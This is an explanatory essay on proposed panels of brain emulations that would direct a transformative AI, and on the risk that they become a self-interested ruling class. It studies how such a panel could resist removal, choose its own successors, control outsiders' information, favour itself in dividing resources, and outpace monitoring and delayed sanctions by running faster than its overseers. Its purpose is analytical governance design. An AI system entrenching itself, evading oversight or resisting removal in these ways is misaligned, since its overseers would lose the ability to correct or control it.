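# Emulated governing panels and the risk of a self-interested ruling class

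## What an emulated governing panel is and why it might turn on the people it serves

An emulated governing panel is a proposed small group of emulations that would jointly decide what a transformative AI does. An emulation, or upload, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, and that biological person is its template. A transformative AI is one powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The panel would hold its power on behalf of outsiders, meaning everyone outside the panel whom it has a duty to serve, especially people who never became emulations.

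The case for such a panel is that emulated human minds would already have human values, so nobody would have to write those values into a machine. But they would also have human ambition, loyalty to friends and a liking for comfort. If a few of them controlled the most powerful technology on Earth, with no one above them, they might come to rule for their own benefit. No such panel or human emulation exists, so the evidence consists of reasoning about what emulations would be like and findings about human institutions, which apply to emulations only by analogy.

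### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in emulating a brain. First, researchers record which neurons fire and when, while the brain is alive. Next, after death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, modellers turn the connectome into a running program. They give each neuron equations for how it responds to its inputs, give each synapse (the junction between two neurons) a strength and a rule for how that strength changes, and tune the model until it reproduces the recorded activity. The emulation also needs a robotic or virtual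 body to provide sensory input and carry out movements.

The scan destroys the brain, so a template who agrees to it dies, at least biologically, and the resulting panel member has no living original among the outsiders.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A candidate for a panel that merely resembles its template in tested situations may behave quite differently in an untested one, such as directing a transformative AI.

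Once a mind runs as software, its operators can do things to it that nobody can do to a person. They can copy it, and the two copies share every memory up to that moment and then diverge. They can pause it without it noticing. They can save its state as a snapshot and later restart it from there, with no memory of anything that happened after the snapshot. They can also run it faster than a biological brain. The speed-up is the number of subjective years (years as the emulation experiences them) that pass in one calendar year. Whoever controls the computers has all these powers, and that may or may not be the panel itself.

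Hardware limits how much faster than real time an emulation can run. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates a maximum speed-up of about 5 times with current connections between chips, though its estimates are rough and partly the work of a language model. A detailed brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the processors must finish one step and exchange results before the next begins. At a speed-up of 5, each step has 20 microseconds of real time, and computation alone takes about 11. At 10, each step has only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the computation. At 100, each step has one microsecond, roughly the time a single message needs to cross the network and come back.

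### The state of the technology in late 2026

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. The most advanced model of the worm reproduces basic crawling but cannot learn.

Most of the recent excitement is about the fruit fly. On 3 September 2026 the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) show in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* says the map covers over 166,000 neurons and is a structural basis for models, not a perfect digital copy of the fly. Within days hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026) responded in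 *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and explained that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength and delay of a synapse or the electrical properties of a cell.

Half a year earlier, a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had claimed such an upload. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses working in a virtual body. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* countered that walking and grooming were routines already in the body model, and that the brain model only switched them on. Two weeks after the claim, The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reported that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had trained a network based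 on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly. Convincing behavior is therefore weak evidence of a copied mind. Anyone who has to certify a future panel member will face the same difficulty, with behavior that is far more convincing.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. They have densely reconstructed one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. Costs are falling, though. Max Schons, one of those colleagues, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a full mouse map could now take about five years and $100 million. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons thinks a human brain will likely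 run on a computer in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date.

A complete human wiring diagram would not be enough to produce a panel member fit to serve. Most current models hold the synapses fixed, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation built this way would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, because it could not form new memories. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are the least understood part of the problem. Small errors in these rules could produce an emulation that is recognisably like the person it was copied from but differs in learning, emotional control and personality, so vetting that person is no substitute for vetting the emulation.

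### Why some people want emulations in charge

Engineers do not know how to write down everything people value, and they have trouble checking whether an AI has learned it from examples. A person already has values, including ones nobody can articulate, and a faithful copy of their brain would keep them. Schons says he came to brain emulation largely for this reason, and that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain of it.

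The most familiar proposal that builds on the idea is a trusted team of fast uploads. Its backers would copy a few people of good judgement, run them at high speed through the period when somebody might build a dangerous AI, and use the extra thinking time to hold that AI off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that this is unlikely to work. Human emulation would probably arrive after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human cognitive work), and even with such AI to help, developing it would take at least six months and more likely over a year. One emulation would then occupy some 20,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, at about $40,000 an hour, and ordinary AI would outperform it at almost any task. The essay concludes that emulations could matter only if the world had already agreed to halt AI development. That is a serious objection to the timing,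 and it also raises a problem for governance, because the team would be useful only when it had no rivals.

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different plan in 2025. He would train a program to imitate a living person, guided by recordings from that person's brain, until the imitation amounts to an emulation. The original person stays alive. Once the technique is well tested, Wyeth wants to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. He does not believe that all people share a set of "human values", and he thinks each emulation inherits the values of its original. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would protect that person if it came to power. Even if he is right, this would protect only the people who had been emulated.

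In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed giving simulated people the narrower job of setting the AI's goal. He defined the goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after deliberating in a sealed virtual environment with practically unlimited time and computing power. The AI need not run the deliberation; it acts on its best estimate of how the deliberation would end. A later scheme, the insulated goal-program, has the AI carry out a program that is closed to outside influence, in which simulated people can work out what should happen. The seal stops the AI from manipulating the deliberators, but it also stops outsiders from correcting them, and people might discover a self-serving goal only when the AI was already pursuing it.

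A single emulated person could do all this, but that would impose one person's quirks on everybody, and an error in the scan would become an error in the government. On a panel, other members can notice such problems and object. Wyeth relies on this. If a few of his uploads turn out to be sociopaths, he expects the rest to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This safeguard fails if the rest are unwilling to act, if they collude, or if most of them are copies of one another. A panel also needs rules of procedure. Wyeth points out that a crowd of simulated minds has no joint values until somebody specifies how they interact and vote, and he suspects that the outcome would depend rather arbitrarily on those choices. The panel's designers would therefore decide part of what its values are.

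### Who uploads everyone else?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, raised the central worry with Wyeth in an online discussion of the 2025 plan. Dai had assumed that Wyeth meant to upload everyone at once, or as close to that as possible. He asked how Wyeth could otherwise count on a place for himself, and why the first uploads would upload everyone else once they held power.

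Wyeth replied that he could not ensure his place in the first batch, though he would fight for it. If he got in, he would probably try to upload many rationalists (members of the online community where the two were talking) in the second batch, and he would not make himself sole ruler. Elsewhere in the discussion, he trusted in regulation and careful selection of the first few batches.

This candid answer concedes most of the point. Ten others might not do what one man probably would, and Dai was thinking of the old saying about power and corruption. Wyeth would also start the second batch with people who think much as he does. That isn't sinister, since most people would start with those they know and trust, but a first batch that chooses the second by affinity is well on its way to becoming a closed group.

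A shortage of chips, as well as selfishness, could stop the first uploads from uploading everyone else. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adopts a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, those could run 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else. Running 8 billion would take 1.6 million times as many chips. A panel could truthfully cite this shortage for many years as its reason for not uploading outsiders, and outsiders would need their own knowledge of the hardware to tell when the reason had become a pretext.

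Many outsiders may not want to be emulated, especially if the scan kills them. Dai's question still applies in its general form, which is what would make a group that no longer needs anyone's permission keep acting for the people outside it.

### Four signs of a ruling class

A ruling class is a group that holds power for its own benefit, controls who joins it, and cannot be removed by its subjects. Whether the rulers are people or emulations, the way their panel is set up is easier to check than their motives or who benefits from their rule. Four arrangements indicate that a panel has become a ruling class or is about to.

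1. The panel picks its successors. Members choose new members, or decide which copy or which snapshot takes an empty seat.
2. It sets its own rewards. For an emulation these would be computing power, a higher speed-up, pleasant virtual surroundings, further copies of itself and a promise that it will go on running.
3. Outsiders cannot remove it. A right of dismissal on paper counts for little unless somebody outside can in fact stop the machines on which the members run, and unless the AI then obeys their replacements.
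4. It controls what outsiders know. Members decide which records outsiders see, or outsiders get their information about the panel from the very AI that the panel directs.

Many tolerable human institutions have one of these features. Many company boards nominate their own new members, many parliaments vote on their own pay, and some judges serve for life. The trouble comes when the features are combined, because each removes the remedy for another. Outsiders can put up with generous rewards if they can dismiss the members. If they cannot, but know what the members are doing, they can at least protest and refuse to cooperate. A panel that also controls the information can hide all the other features from them.

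The four signs measure a loss of control, which is not quite the same as misrule. A panel might govern kindly for a while despite showing all of them, or favour its members' families or home countries without showing any.

### Twelve members and 8 billion outsiders

The running example is a panel of twelve emulations, each of a different person, that think 100 times faster than outsiders and have a mandate to serve 8 billion of them. There is one member for about every 667 million outsiders. The members have 100 subjective days to confer in each calendar day, and a century in each calendar year. When an outsider takes an hour to answer a question, the members wait more than four subjective days for the reply.

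The assumed speed-up is bold, at twenty times the ceiling of about 5 for current hardware. It would require better machines or compressed emulations. At a more believable speed-up of 5, five days would pass for the panel in each calendar day. Even at that speed, the twelve emulations would need about 240,000 chips, at an estimated 20,000 each, and would cost some $480,000 an hour to run.

Nobody has observed such a panel at work. Scholars have studied self-serving rulers in parliaments, courts, company boards and one-party states, whose members sleep, age and die, live at the same pace as those they govern, and cannot be restarted from a snapshot. This evidence applies to the twelve by analogy. The analogy is strongest for findings about motives and incentives, since a faithful emulation would keep the motives of its template. It is much weaker for findings that depend on time, mortality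 or how many helpers a ruler needs, because emulation changes these.

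## Judging whether the members would want to favour themselves

A faithful emulation of a decent person would have human values, but that does not mean it would care much about anybody else. Two hungry people who both value bread share a value, but they may well fight over the bread.

### Having human values and caring about humans

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, argues that uploads are not aligned with humans because humans are not aligned with one another. He calls an agent aligned if its only final goal is whatever is best for the people it serves, and it looks after itself only so that it can keep helping them. The closest human attitude is love, which people reserve for a few others, and even good parents fall short of his standard. With everyone else, people rely on locks, courts and police. Stalin's human desires, for example, did not benefit the citizens of Russia.

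Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience and some instinct for fairness, and that this would make uploads less dangerous than a machine with no regard for human life. But he thinks people behave tolerably because they live under law among others of similar ability, and he would not trust the same people with superhuman abilities. He thinks only a well-aligned AI, at least twice as smart as the smartest upload, could keep the uploads behaving well, so safe uploading depends on solving AI alignment and is not, as some hope, a way to solve it.

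His basic distinction is right, and defenders of a panel have to accept it. His conclusion is weaker, because he measures uploads against a selflessness that he himself compares to an angel's. A panel could work with moderately selfish members if somebody can hold them to limits. He is also describing uploads that race to enhance their own intelligence, which a panel's rules might forbid.

### Values that point back at their owner

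A word is indexical if its reference depends on who uses it, as with "I" and "here". Values can be indexical too. Two people who each want to be in charge are rivals, even though their values can be described in identical words, whereas two people who want malaria eradicated want the same thing and are natural allies. An emulation inherits its template's indexical values, but they now refer to the emulation, so if the template wanted security "for me", the panel member wants security for itself.

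Wei Dai, who asked why the first uploads would upload everyone else, has long been puzzled by selfish values. In *Where do selfish values come from?* he points out that a brain does not contain a description of its owner at birth, so people cannot be born caring about that particular person. One explanation for selfishness is that people care about the pleasures and pains they themselves perceive.

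A case from the discussion under his essay illustrates how copying affects an egoist of this kind. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes it will give the other copy two units, since both copies will be his continuations. But the copy that chooses will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the one unit. The egoist can foresee this and would want to change his values before he is copied. Similarly, a candidate for the panel may sincerely agree before the scan that one copy should later give up its seat to another, but the sitting copy may want to keep the seat even if the scan had no faults.

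Dai also fears where reflection might lead. In his 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, he called uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok" but a lot scarier than his preferred plan, which begins with a long pause in AI development. His reasons were that power corrupts and that selfish values might be "normative or convergent". Values are convergent if different people tend to arrive at them after enough thought, and normative if those people would be right to hold them. If selfish values are like this, choosing wise and patient members would be no protection, and giving them a century of subjective time in each calendar year would only make them selfish sooner.

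Reflection could also make members less selfish. Dai's essay considers a person who regards the growth of selfishness as a mistake and reverses it until they have no selfish values. He does not know whether people should do that or keep the values they have. Nobody has observed a century of uninterrupted reflection, so a panel's designers should not count on it to make members better or worse.

Indexical values need not be selfish in the ordinary sense. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on digital minds, pointed out in another online discussion that concern for one's own group is also indexical, so it gives different groups different values. A member who would never enrich herself might still favour her children, her country or her church. Among twelve members from twelve countries, some of these loyalties would cancel out, but a loyalty to emulations would not, because all twelve are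 emulations.

### Does power corrupt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts. Among early humans, a man who gained power and used it to take more wives and more meat for his children left more descendants. He could not win followers by announcing that plan, and people don't always lie convincingly. Evolution could therefore favour men who honestly believed that the present chiefs were corrupt and the tribe needed better ones, and who did not foresee how much they would enjoy power once they had it.

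If Yudkowsky is right, a candidate's sincerity before appointment is poor evidence of how they would behave in power, and a faithful scan would copy the person's response to power as well as their conscience. There would be no reason for an AI designed from scratch to have that response. The fidelity that makes emulations attractive as rulers would be a disadvantage here.

The explanation is plausible but speculative, and Yudkowsky lets his readers call it a just-so story if they must. He also mentions the serious difficulty that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, with the adult men keeping any one of them from rising far above the rest. One reader objected that Hitler and Stalin fit the theory badly, because they used their power to get more power and very little of it for personal indulgence. Yudkowsky does not think the temptation is irresistible, and gives the example of George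 Washington, who refused a crown. He adds that people who have resisted the temptation should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power rather than conclude that they can hold it safely.

Experiments provide better evidence, although they involve biological people with very little power. Historical cases leave it unclear whether power corrupts people or attracts corrupt people. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, separated these explanations by assigning the power themselves. They used variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the others have to accept the result. Government Executive (2014) reported that the subjects came from a Swiss university and were randomly assigned to be leaders or followers. For every 5 units that leaders added to their own payoff, their followers lost 6, so greedy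 leaders reduced the group's total payoff.

Bendahan and colleagues treated power as having two components: the number of people who depend on a leader and the leader's discretion, or range of available choices. In their first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more discretion independently predicted more corruption. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both high power and high baseline testosterone. Honesty, as measured by a personality test, predicted how leaders behaved at the start but, contrary to the experimenters' expectations, did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

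To explain why this might happen, Bendahan and colleagues give a simple model. A leader starts with L and takes an amount x, where each unit is worth l to the leader. Social norms permit an amount n. Each unit beyond n causes psychological discomfort c(p), which depends on the leader's power p. The leader's utility is then

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0).

Up to the norm, n, the leader gains from taking more and feels no discomfort. Beyond n, taking more benefits the leader only if l exceeds c(p), which is assumed to fall as power rises. Gain and discomfort both grow in proportion to the excess, so unless they are exactly equal, the leader either stops at the norm or takes as much as possible. A panel member who fitted this model could behave well for years and then change abruptly after a modest increase in power, though real people are presumably less mechanical.

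Experiments in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders with three followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way than leaders with one. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found, in both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, that the effect of power depended on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest, while people with a strong one were less likely to, and power made them more aware of the moral side of a decision. A review of the field, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), also suggests that individual differences may determine whether power has good or bad effects.

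Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so one may protect people where the other does not. Still, the dictator games deserve more weight here, because their leaders had real power over real money. Many studies of power rely on priming, which asks subjects to imagine having power or recall a time when they had it. Bendahan and colleagues object that the power is hypothetical, the stakes are low, and subjects may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly.

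The panel would have 8 billion followers and far more discretion than any laboratory can offer. This puts it well outside the tested range on both components of power, in the direction in which corruption increased. The testosterone finding is the hardest to apply to the panel, since an emulation has no bloodstream. Its modellers would have to imitate the effects of hormones on the brain, and could presumably choose the hormone level. Judging from the experiments, it is reasonable to expect that many members would drift towards serving themselves, and unlikely that outsiders could prevent this simply by appointing honest people.

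### Why generosity might be cheap

The best reply to the worry is that members who favour themselves might still not want very much. A second house improves a person's life less than the first did, and a tenth hardly improves it at all. If the panel's AI made the world enormously richer, a tiny share of the wealth would satisfy nearly all the members' wishes. Even a weak concern for outsiders could then lead them to give away most of the rest.

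Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply this reasoning to a related problem, how to divide resources between humans and digital minds that can get far more well-being from the same resources. They consider giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Measured by total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total resources would be so large.

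The twelve-member panel makes it possible to put numbers on the reply. Suppose the panel takes a fraction x of everything and divides it equally, so that each member gets x/12 and the outsiders together get 1 − x. Each member puts a weight of 1 on the logarithm of their own share and 9 on the logarithm of the outsiders' total. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, because every doubling of a share is worth the same however large the share already is. Each member then wants to maximise

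ln(x/12) + 9·ln(1 − x).

Taking a little more raises the first term at the rate 1/x and lowers the second at the rate 9/(1 − x). The two rates are equal when 1 − x = 9x, which gives x = 0.1, so the panel takes 10%.

If the AI made the world 100 times richer, outsiders would be 90 times richer on average under this arrangement than they are today. They would gain as long as total wealth grew by more than about 11%. But each member would have 0.83% of everything, which is about 74 million times the average outsider's share of about one part in 8.9 billion.

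Even if the members were more generous and gave the outsiders a weight of 99 instead of 9, the panel would take 1% and each member would still have 6.7 million times an outsider's share. Shares would be equal only at a weight of about 667 million, the number of outsiders per member.

The result also depends on how the panel decides. If each member sets their own reward and treats what the others take as fixed, each keeps taking until their share is one ninth of what remains for the outsiders. Together, the twelve members then take 12/21 of everything, or 57%. All of them think this is worse than the 10% they would have agreed on together, because each cares about the outsiders and would have liked the other eleven to leave more. Even well-meaning members could therefore take too much if each decided alone, so designers should make them set their rewards jointly and openly.

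Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that in a good future everybody should have access to a fantastically good life and at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that present humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%. If the panel divided the whole accessible universe and kept its 10%, the average outsider would still get more than 100,000 times that quadrillionth. The panel could meet all these minimums and still give each member 74 million times as much as the average outsider.

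### Wants that no palace satisfies

How much that ratio matters depends on what a share can buy. Outsiders who live splendidly might not mind that twelve others have vastly more comfort, but they would have good reason to object if the wealth bought control over them.

Dearnaley doesn't believe "for a moment" that virtual dictators would be harmless because they would want only virtual palaces, food and servants, which are easy to provide. Rulers also want security, financial reserves, the admiration of their near-equals and the power to make people behave as the ruler thinks they should. They want good things for their relatives too, some of whom would still be biological. Many of these wants concern what other people do, so a private virtual world cannot satisfy them. He adds that dictators almost never retire once they have a nice enough palace, because by then they have made too many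 enemies to give up power safely.

The diminishing-returns argument is especially weak for status, because status is relative. A member who wants to stand above everyone else gains nothing from growth that raises everyone equally. The calculation also omits obedience, so a panel could leave outsiders 90% of all wealth and still dictate how they use it.

An emulation's material wants may also not taper off as a biological person's do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people can only live so long, feel so much joy and have so many children. An emulation could use extra hardware to gain extra subjective years. They expect the gains from running faster to be roughly proportional to spending at first, and to diminish only as speeds approach the limits of technology. A desire for more copies of oneself might not diminish at all. This weakens the case for using a logarithm in the calculation, though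 it is unclear by how much. But members would start with the tastes of their templates, and most people have probably never wanted a thousand copies of themselves. Wyeth, for example, says that most of his preferences seem to have diminishing returns.

The argument that members would be generous because they would give up little by sharing is therefore fairly convincing for material goods, at least in the panel's early years. But such generosity would not protect outsiders from members who want to stay in charge.

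### What emulations could fairly ask for

Twelve emulations might disagree about religion, taxes and much else, but they would share an interest in computing power, running speed, safety from deletion and the right to copy themselves. Serving those interests would take chips and electricity that outsiders could have used, and would require outsiders to give up some control.

None of these interests is corrupt in itself. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on a computer or they came into existence in different ways. They allow that digital minds very unlike human ones may call for different treatment, but they do not extend this exception to whole brain emulations. They also hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. If they are right, deleting a panel member is a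 grave matter, and outsiders who dismissed every request from the panel as greed would be prejudiced.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal status does not always require identical treatment. It also does not entitle anyone to rule. For each interest, a fair claim can sound much like a self-serving one.

| Interest | Fair claim | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Enough to live decently and do the work | A surplus that members keep as a reward or a reserve |
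| Running speed | The speed that the work requires | A permanent lead over all other emulations |
| Safety from deletion | Nobody may erase members who lose office | Nobody may remove members from office |
| Copying | The same rules as for every other emulation | Extra copies that bring extra votes or seats |

If every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most copies would have the most votes. Under Dearnaley's rule of "one upload, one vote", all copies of a biological individual share a single vote, along with the original if still alive. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. A panel member and a million copies would then have one vote between them, among some 8 billion.

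Dearnaley applies his rule to votes and also to rights and moral worth, where it is harder to accept. After decades of separate experience, two copies would be different people in most of the ways that matter. Deleting one would look a lot like killing, even if the other continued to vote.

The members' speed might entitle them to a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom think that the well-being gained from a longer life depends on subjective time. At a speed-up of 100, the twelve members live 1,200 subjective years in each calendar year, so they might claim the share of 1,200 ordinary people, or about 0.000015% of the total. Even this very generous allowance for speed comes nowhere near justifying the 10% in the example, which is some 670,000 times more.

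The members could make a larger claim for the hardware they need to do their work. At a speed-up of 5, that hardware would be 0.24% of the AI chips that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects the world to have by the end of 2027. The members could not yet argue that they are cheap to keep, since a single member would cost about $350 million a year on the essay's estimate. That argument would fit the future Shulman and Bostrom imagine, in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

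Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing special rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept similar rules for non-digital minds in comparable circumstances. Outsiders could test the panel's requests the same way. Most people would agree that a government minister should have a salary and bodyguards, and that nobody should kill ministers when they leave office, but few would conclude from this that ministers may never be dismissed.

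Outsiders could also ask whether members would grant the same benefit to an emulation newly made from an ordinary person. This test is easy to pass while the twelve members are the only emulations. At that stage, a law giving emulations more hardware would give it all to the panel, and members who voted for it might believe they were defending a minority.

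## Finding out whether the panel still depends on outsiders

Members who want to stay in charge may still treat outsiders well if they depend on them. A king who lives on taxes has to leave his subjects able to pay, and a general has to feed his soldiers. To find out how much this dependence would restrain a panel, outsiders can list everything it needs to keep running and to get its decisions carried out, such as electricity, spare parts, information and obedience. For each item, they should ask who supplies it, whether those people could really refuse, and how long the panel could manage without it.

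Sociologists, economists and political scientists have theories about when rulers answer to the people they rule. These theories all describe biological people, and some of their conclusions change for emulations, which can be sped up and copied.

### Leaders whom nobody can replace

Robert Michels was a sociologist who studied European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. Their members formally elected every official and could dismiss any of them, but Michels, in *Oligarchy*, explains how they lost control anyway. Thousands of people cannot deliberate together, so they delegate. As the organisation grows, the work becomes too complicated for anyone but full-time officials. Members stop supervising and rely on summary reports, while the leaders master the law, the finances and how to run a meeting. The leaders also control the party newspapers, and may forbid a dissenting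 colleague to publish elsewhere. Eventually nobody else can do their job, and Michels considers this indispensability their main source of power. He called the tendency a law ("Who says organization, says oligarchy"), and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

An indispensable leader can get his way by threatening to resign. Bismarck repeatedly offered his resignation to bring the German emperor back into line. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with their own rank and file, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Unions had tried to keep their leaders from gaining this kind of power. Many early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot, and an Italian farm workers' league would not let its representative negotiate without written authorization signed by every member. Unions gave up such methods once the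 work required skill.

A panel would meet Michels's conditions within weeks. At a speed-up of 100, its members gain a year of experience every 3.65 days. Outsiders would rely on summary reports, quite possibly written by the panel's AI. If that AI obeyed only the panel's twelve members, their offer to resign would frighten outsiders much more than Bismarck's did.

But the speed-up also helps their rivals. A successor who needs ten subjective years to learn the job could be ready in about five weeks, given the same hardware and access to the records. Michels's party members had no way to produce an experienced politician that quickly. The twelve would be indispensable only if they could keep successors away from the machines, the records or the AI.

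### The printers who kept two parties

Michels's iron law has a famous exception in the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset saw that if the union's political system worked, oligarchy was not inevitable. Lipset (1988) recalls studying the union in New York in the early 1950s with Martin Trow and James Coleman. They sampled whole print shops as well as individuals, to compare men of similar background who worked in different surroundings. Their basic sample had only 434 men, but the differences between surroundings were large and consistent.

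Their book, *Union Democracy* (1956), traces the union's democracy to six groups of causes, according to AcaWiki's summary. These include the history of the trade, the printers' status and culture, and the union's own laws. The book mostly compares two factors at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and it is unclear how far the explanation applies to any other organisation.

Later research on unions is more useful for designing a panel. In *Union Democracy*, a survey of that research, Strauss (1991) concludes that oligarchy is not inevitable and that the most important factor is whether members can oppose their leaders without much effort or risk. An opposition needs a secure base that the leaders do not control, such as a large local branch or an official with a separate budget. It also helps if leaders would lose little by leaving office. An airline pilot who becomes a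 union officer earns little more than before and can go back to flying. An unskilled worker may gain a wholly new way of life from union office, and will fight to keep it, fairly or unfairly.

Panel members could have more to lose by leaving office than almost any officeholder before them. A member slowed from 100 times normal speed to normal speed would lose 99% of the subjective time they could otherwise expect in each calendar year, and a member switched off would lose everything. Designers who want members to leave without resisting should therefore guarantee them a decent life afterwards, at a speed not too far below their speed in office.

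Rivalry inside the panel would not be enough to keep it dependent on outsiders. Strauss writes that for twenty years the executive board of the American car workers' union split over each new president, then united behind one candidate, whom the union's convention almost routinely ratified. The members gained little from the disagreement because they never got to choose between the candidates. Six panel members could likewise oppose the other six for a subjective century without giving outsiders a choice. The printers' parties, by contrast, had to win votes from people outside the leadership, and those people knew the trade about as well as the candidates did.

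Outsiders would rarely know the panel's work that well, though emulations who are not on the panel might. Even the printers' success had limits. Strauss found only one other true party system in the literature, in a 13,000-member branch of an Australian ironworkers' union. The printers' democracy later declined, partly because many small branches merged. It also failed his test of openness to women and minorities, which is a reason to doubt that competition among emulations would protect people who were never emulated.

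### Hidden knowledge, hidden acts and late penalties

Economists study a simpler, similar problem in which a principal wants a task done and the agent who does it may have other aims. The agent may know something relevant that the principal does not, which is called hidden information, or do something the principal cannot see, which is called hidden action. For example, if the panel blamed a delay in medical care on a shortage of chips, outsiders might not know whether the shortage was real. They also might not see the panel using the chips to run extra copies of its members. The usual remedies are monitoring, which helps the principal learn what the agent knows and does, and sanctions, which leave the agent worse off if it abuses its position.

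A small calculation shows what happens to sanctions when the agent thinks fast. Suppose a member gains g from an abuse, outsiders detect it with probability q, and the penalty would cost the member L if it came at once. If it comes t calendar years later, a member with speed-up s waits s·t subjective years for it. People usually give less weight to a distant loss than to a near one. If the weight falls by about 3% for each subjective year, the threat deters the member only when

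q·L·(1.03)^(−s·t) > g.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance of detection is one half, and punishment takes one calendar year, the threatened loss is worth about 4.9 times the gain to an ordinary official, which is enough to deter the abuse. For a panel member running 5 times faster, the figure is still 4.3, but at 100 times faster it falls to 0.26 and the threat no longer deters. Outsiders would have to punish that faster member within about six and a half months to deter the abuse. The 3% discount rate is only an assumption, and an emulation that expects to run for thousands of years may be more patient than a person. Still, courts and parliaments often take more than a year to punish anyone.

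Monitoring by people works even less well. If the panel meets for eight hours in each subjective day, it produces 800 hours of discussion per calendar day. An outsider who listens for eight hours hears 1% of it. A hundred listeners could cover all of it, but none would follow the whole argument.

Pausing a member is the remedy that still works best at a speed-up of 100, and it is available to whoever controls the hardware. A paused member gains no subjective time, so outsiders could spend a year on an inquiry without giving the suspect a century to prepare. Hidden action may also be easier to uncover than in a human government, because the members act entirely on machines that can keep a log. Hidden information becomes a worse problem, because outsiders can have a complete log without understanding it. The remedies that still work therefore depend mostly on who controls the machines, and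 that person or company may have its own aims.

### Who could capture the panel

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that applies to it, and that the regulation then works mainly for its benefit. This became the theory of capture, although his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. ProMarket (2021) describes how capture works. A few producers each have much to gain from a favourable rule, so they learn the details, organise and lobby. They finance campaigns and reward helpful politicians with jobs after they leave office. Millions of consumers each lose a little, and most never find out.

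Stigler put it too strongly. Another ProMarket retrospective uses his most famous line as its main example of overclaiming, and the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the examples that support this version. American rules requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may do good on balance, but large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their expense drove many small banks out of business. A panel acting in good faith could similarly make a sensible safety rule that happened to leave its AI's developer with no competitors.

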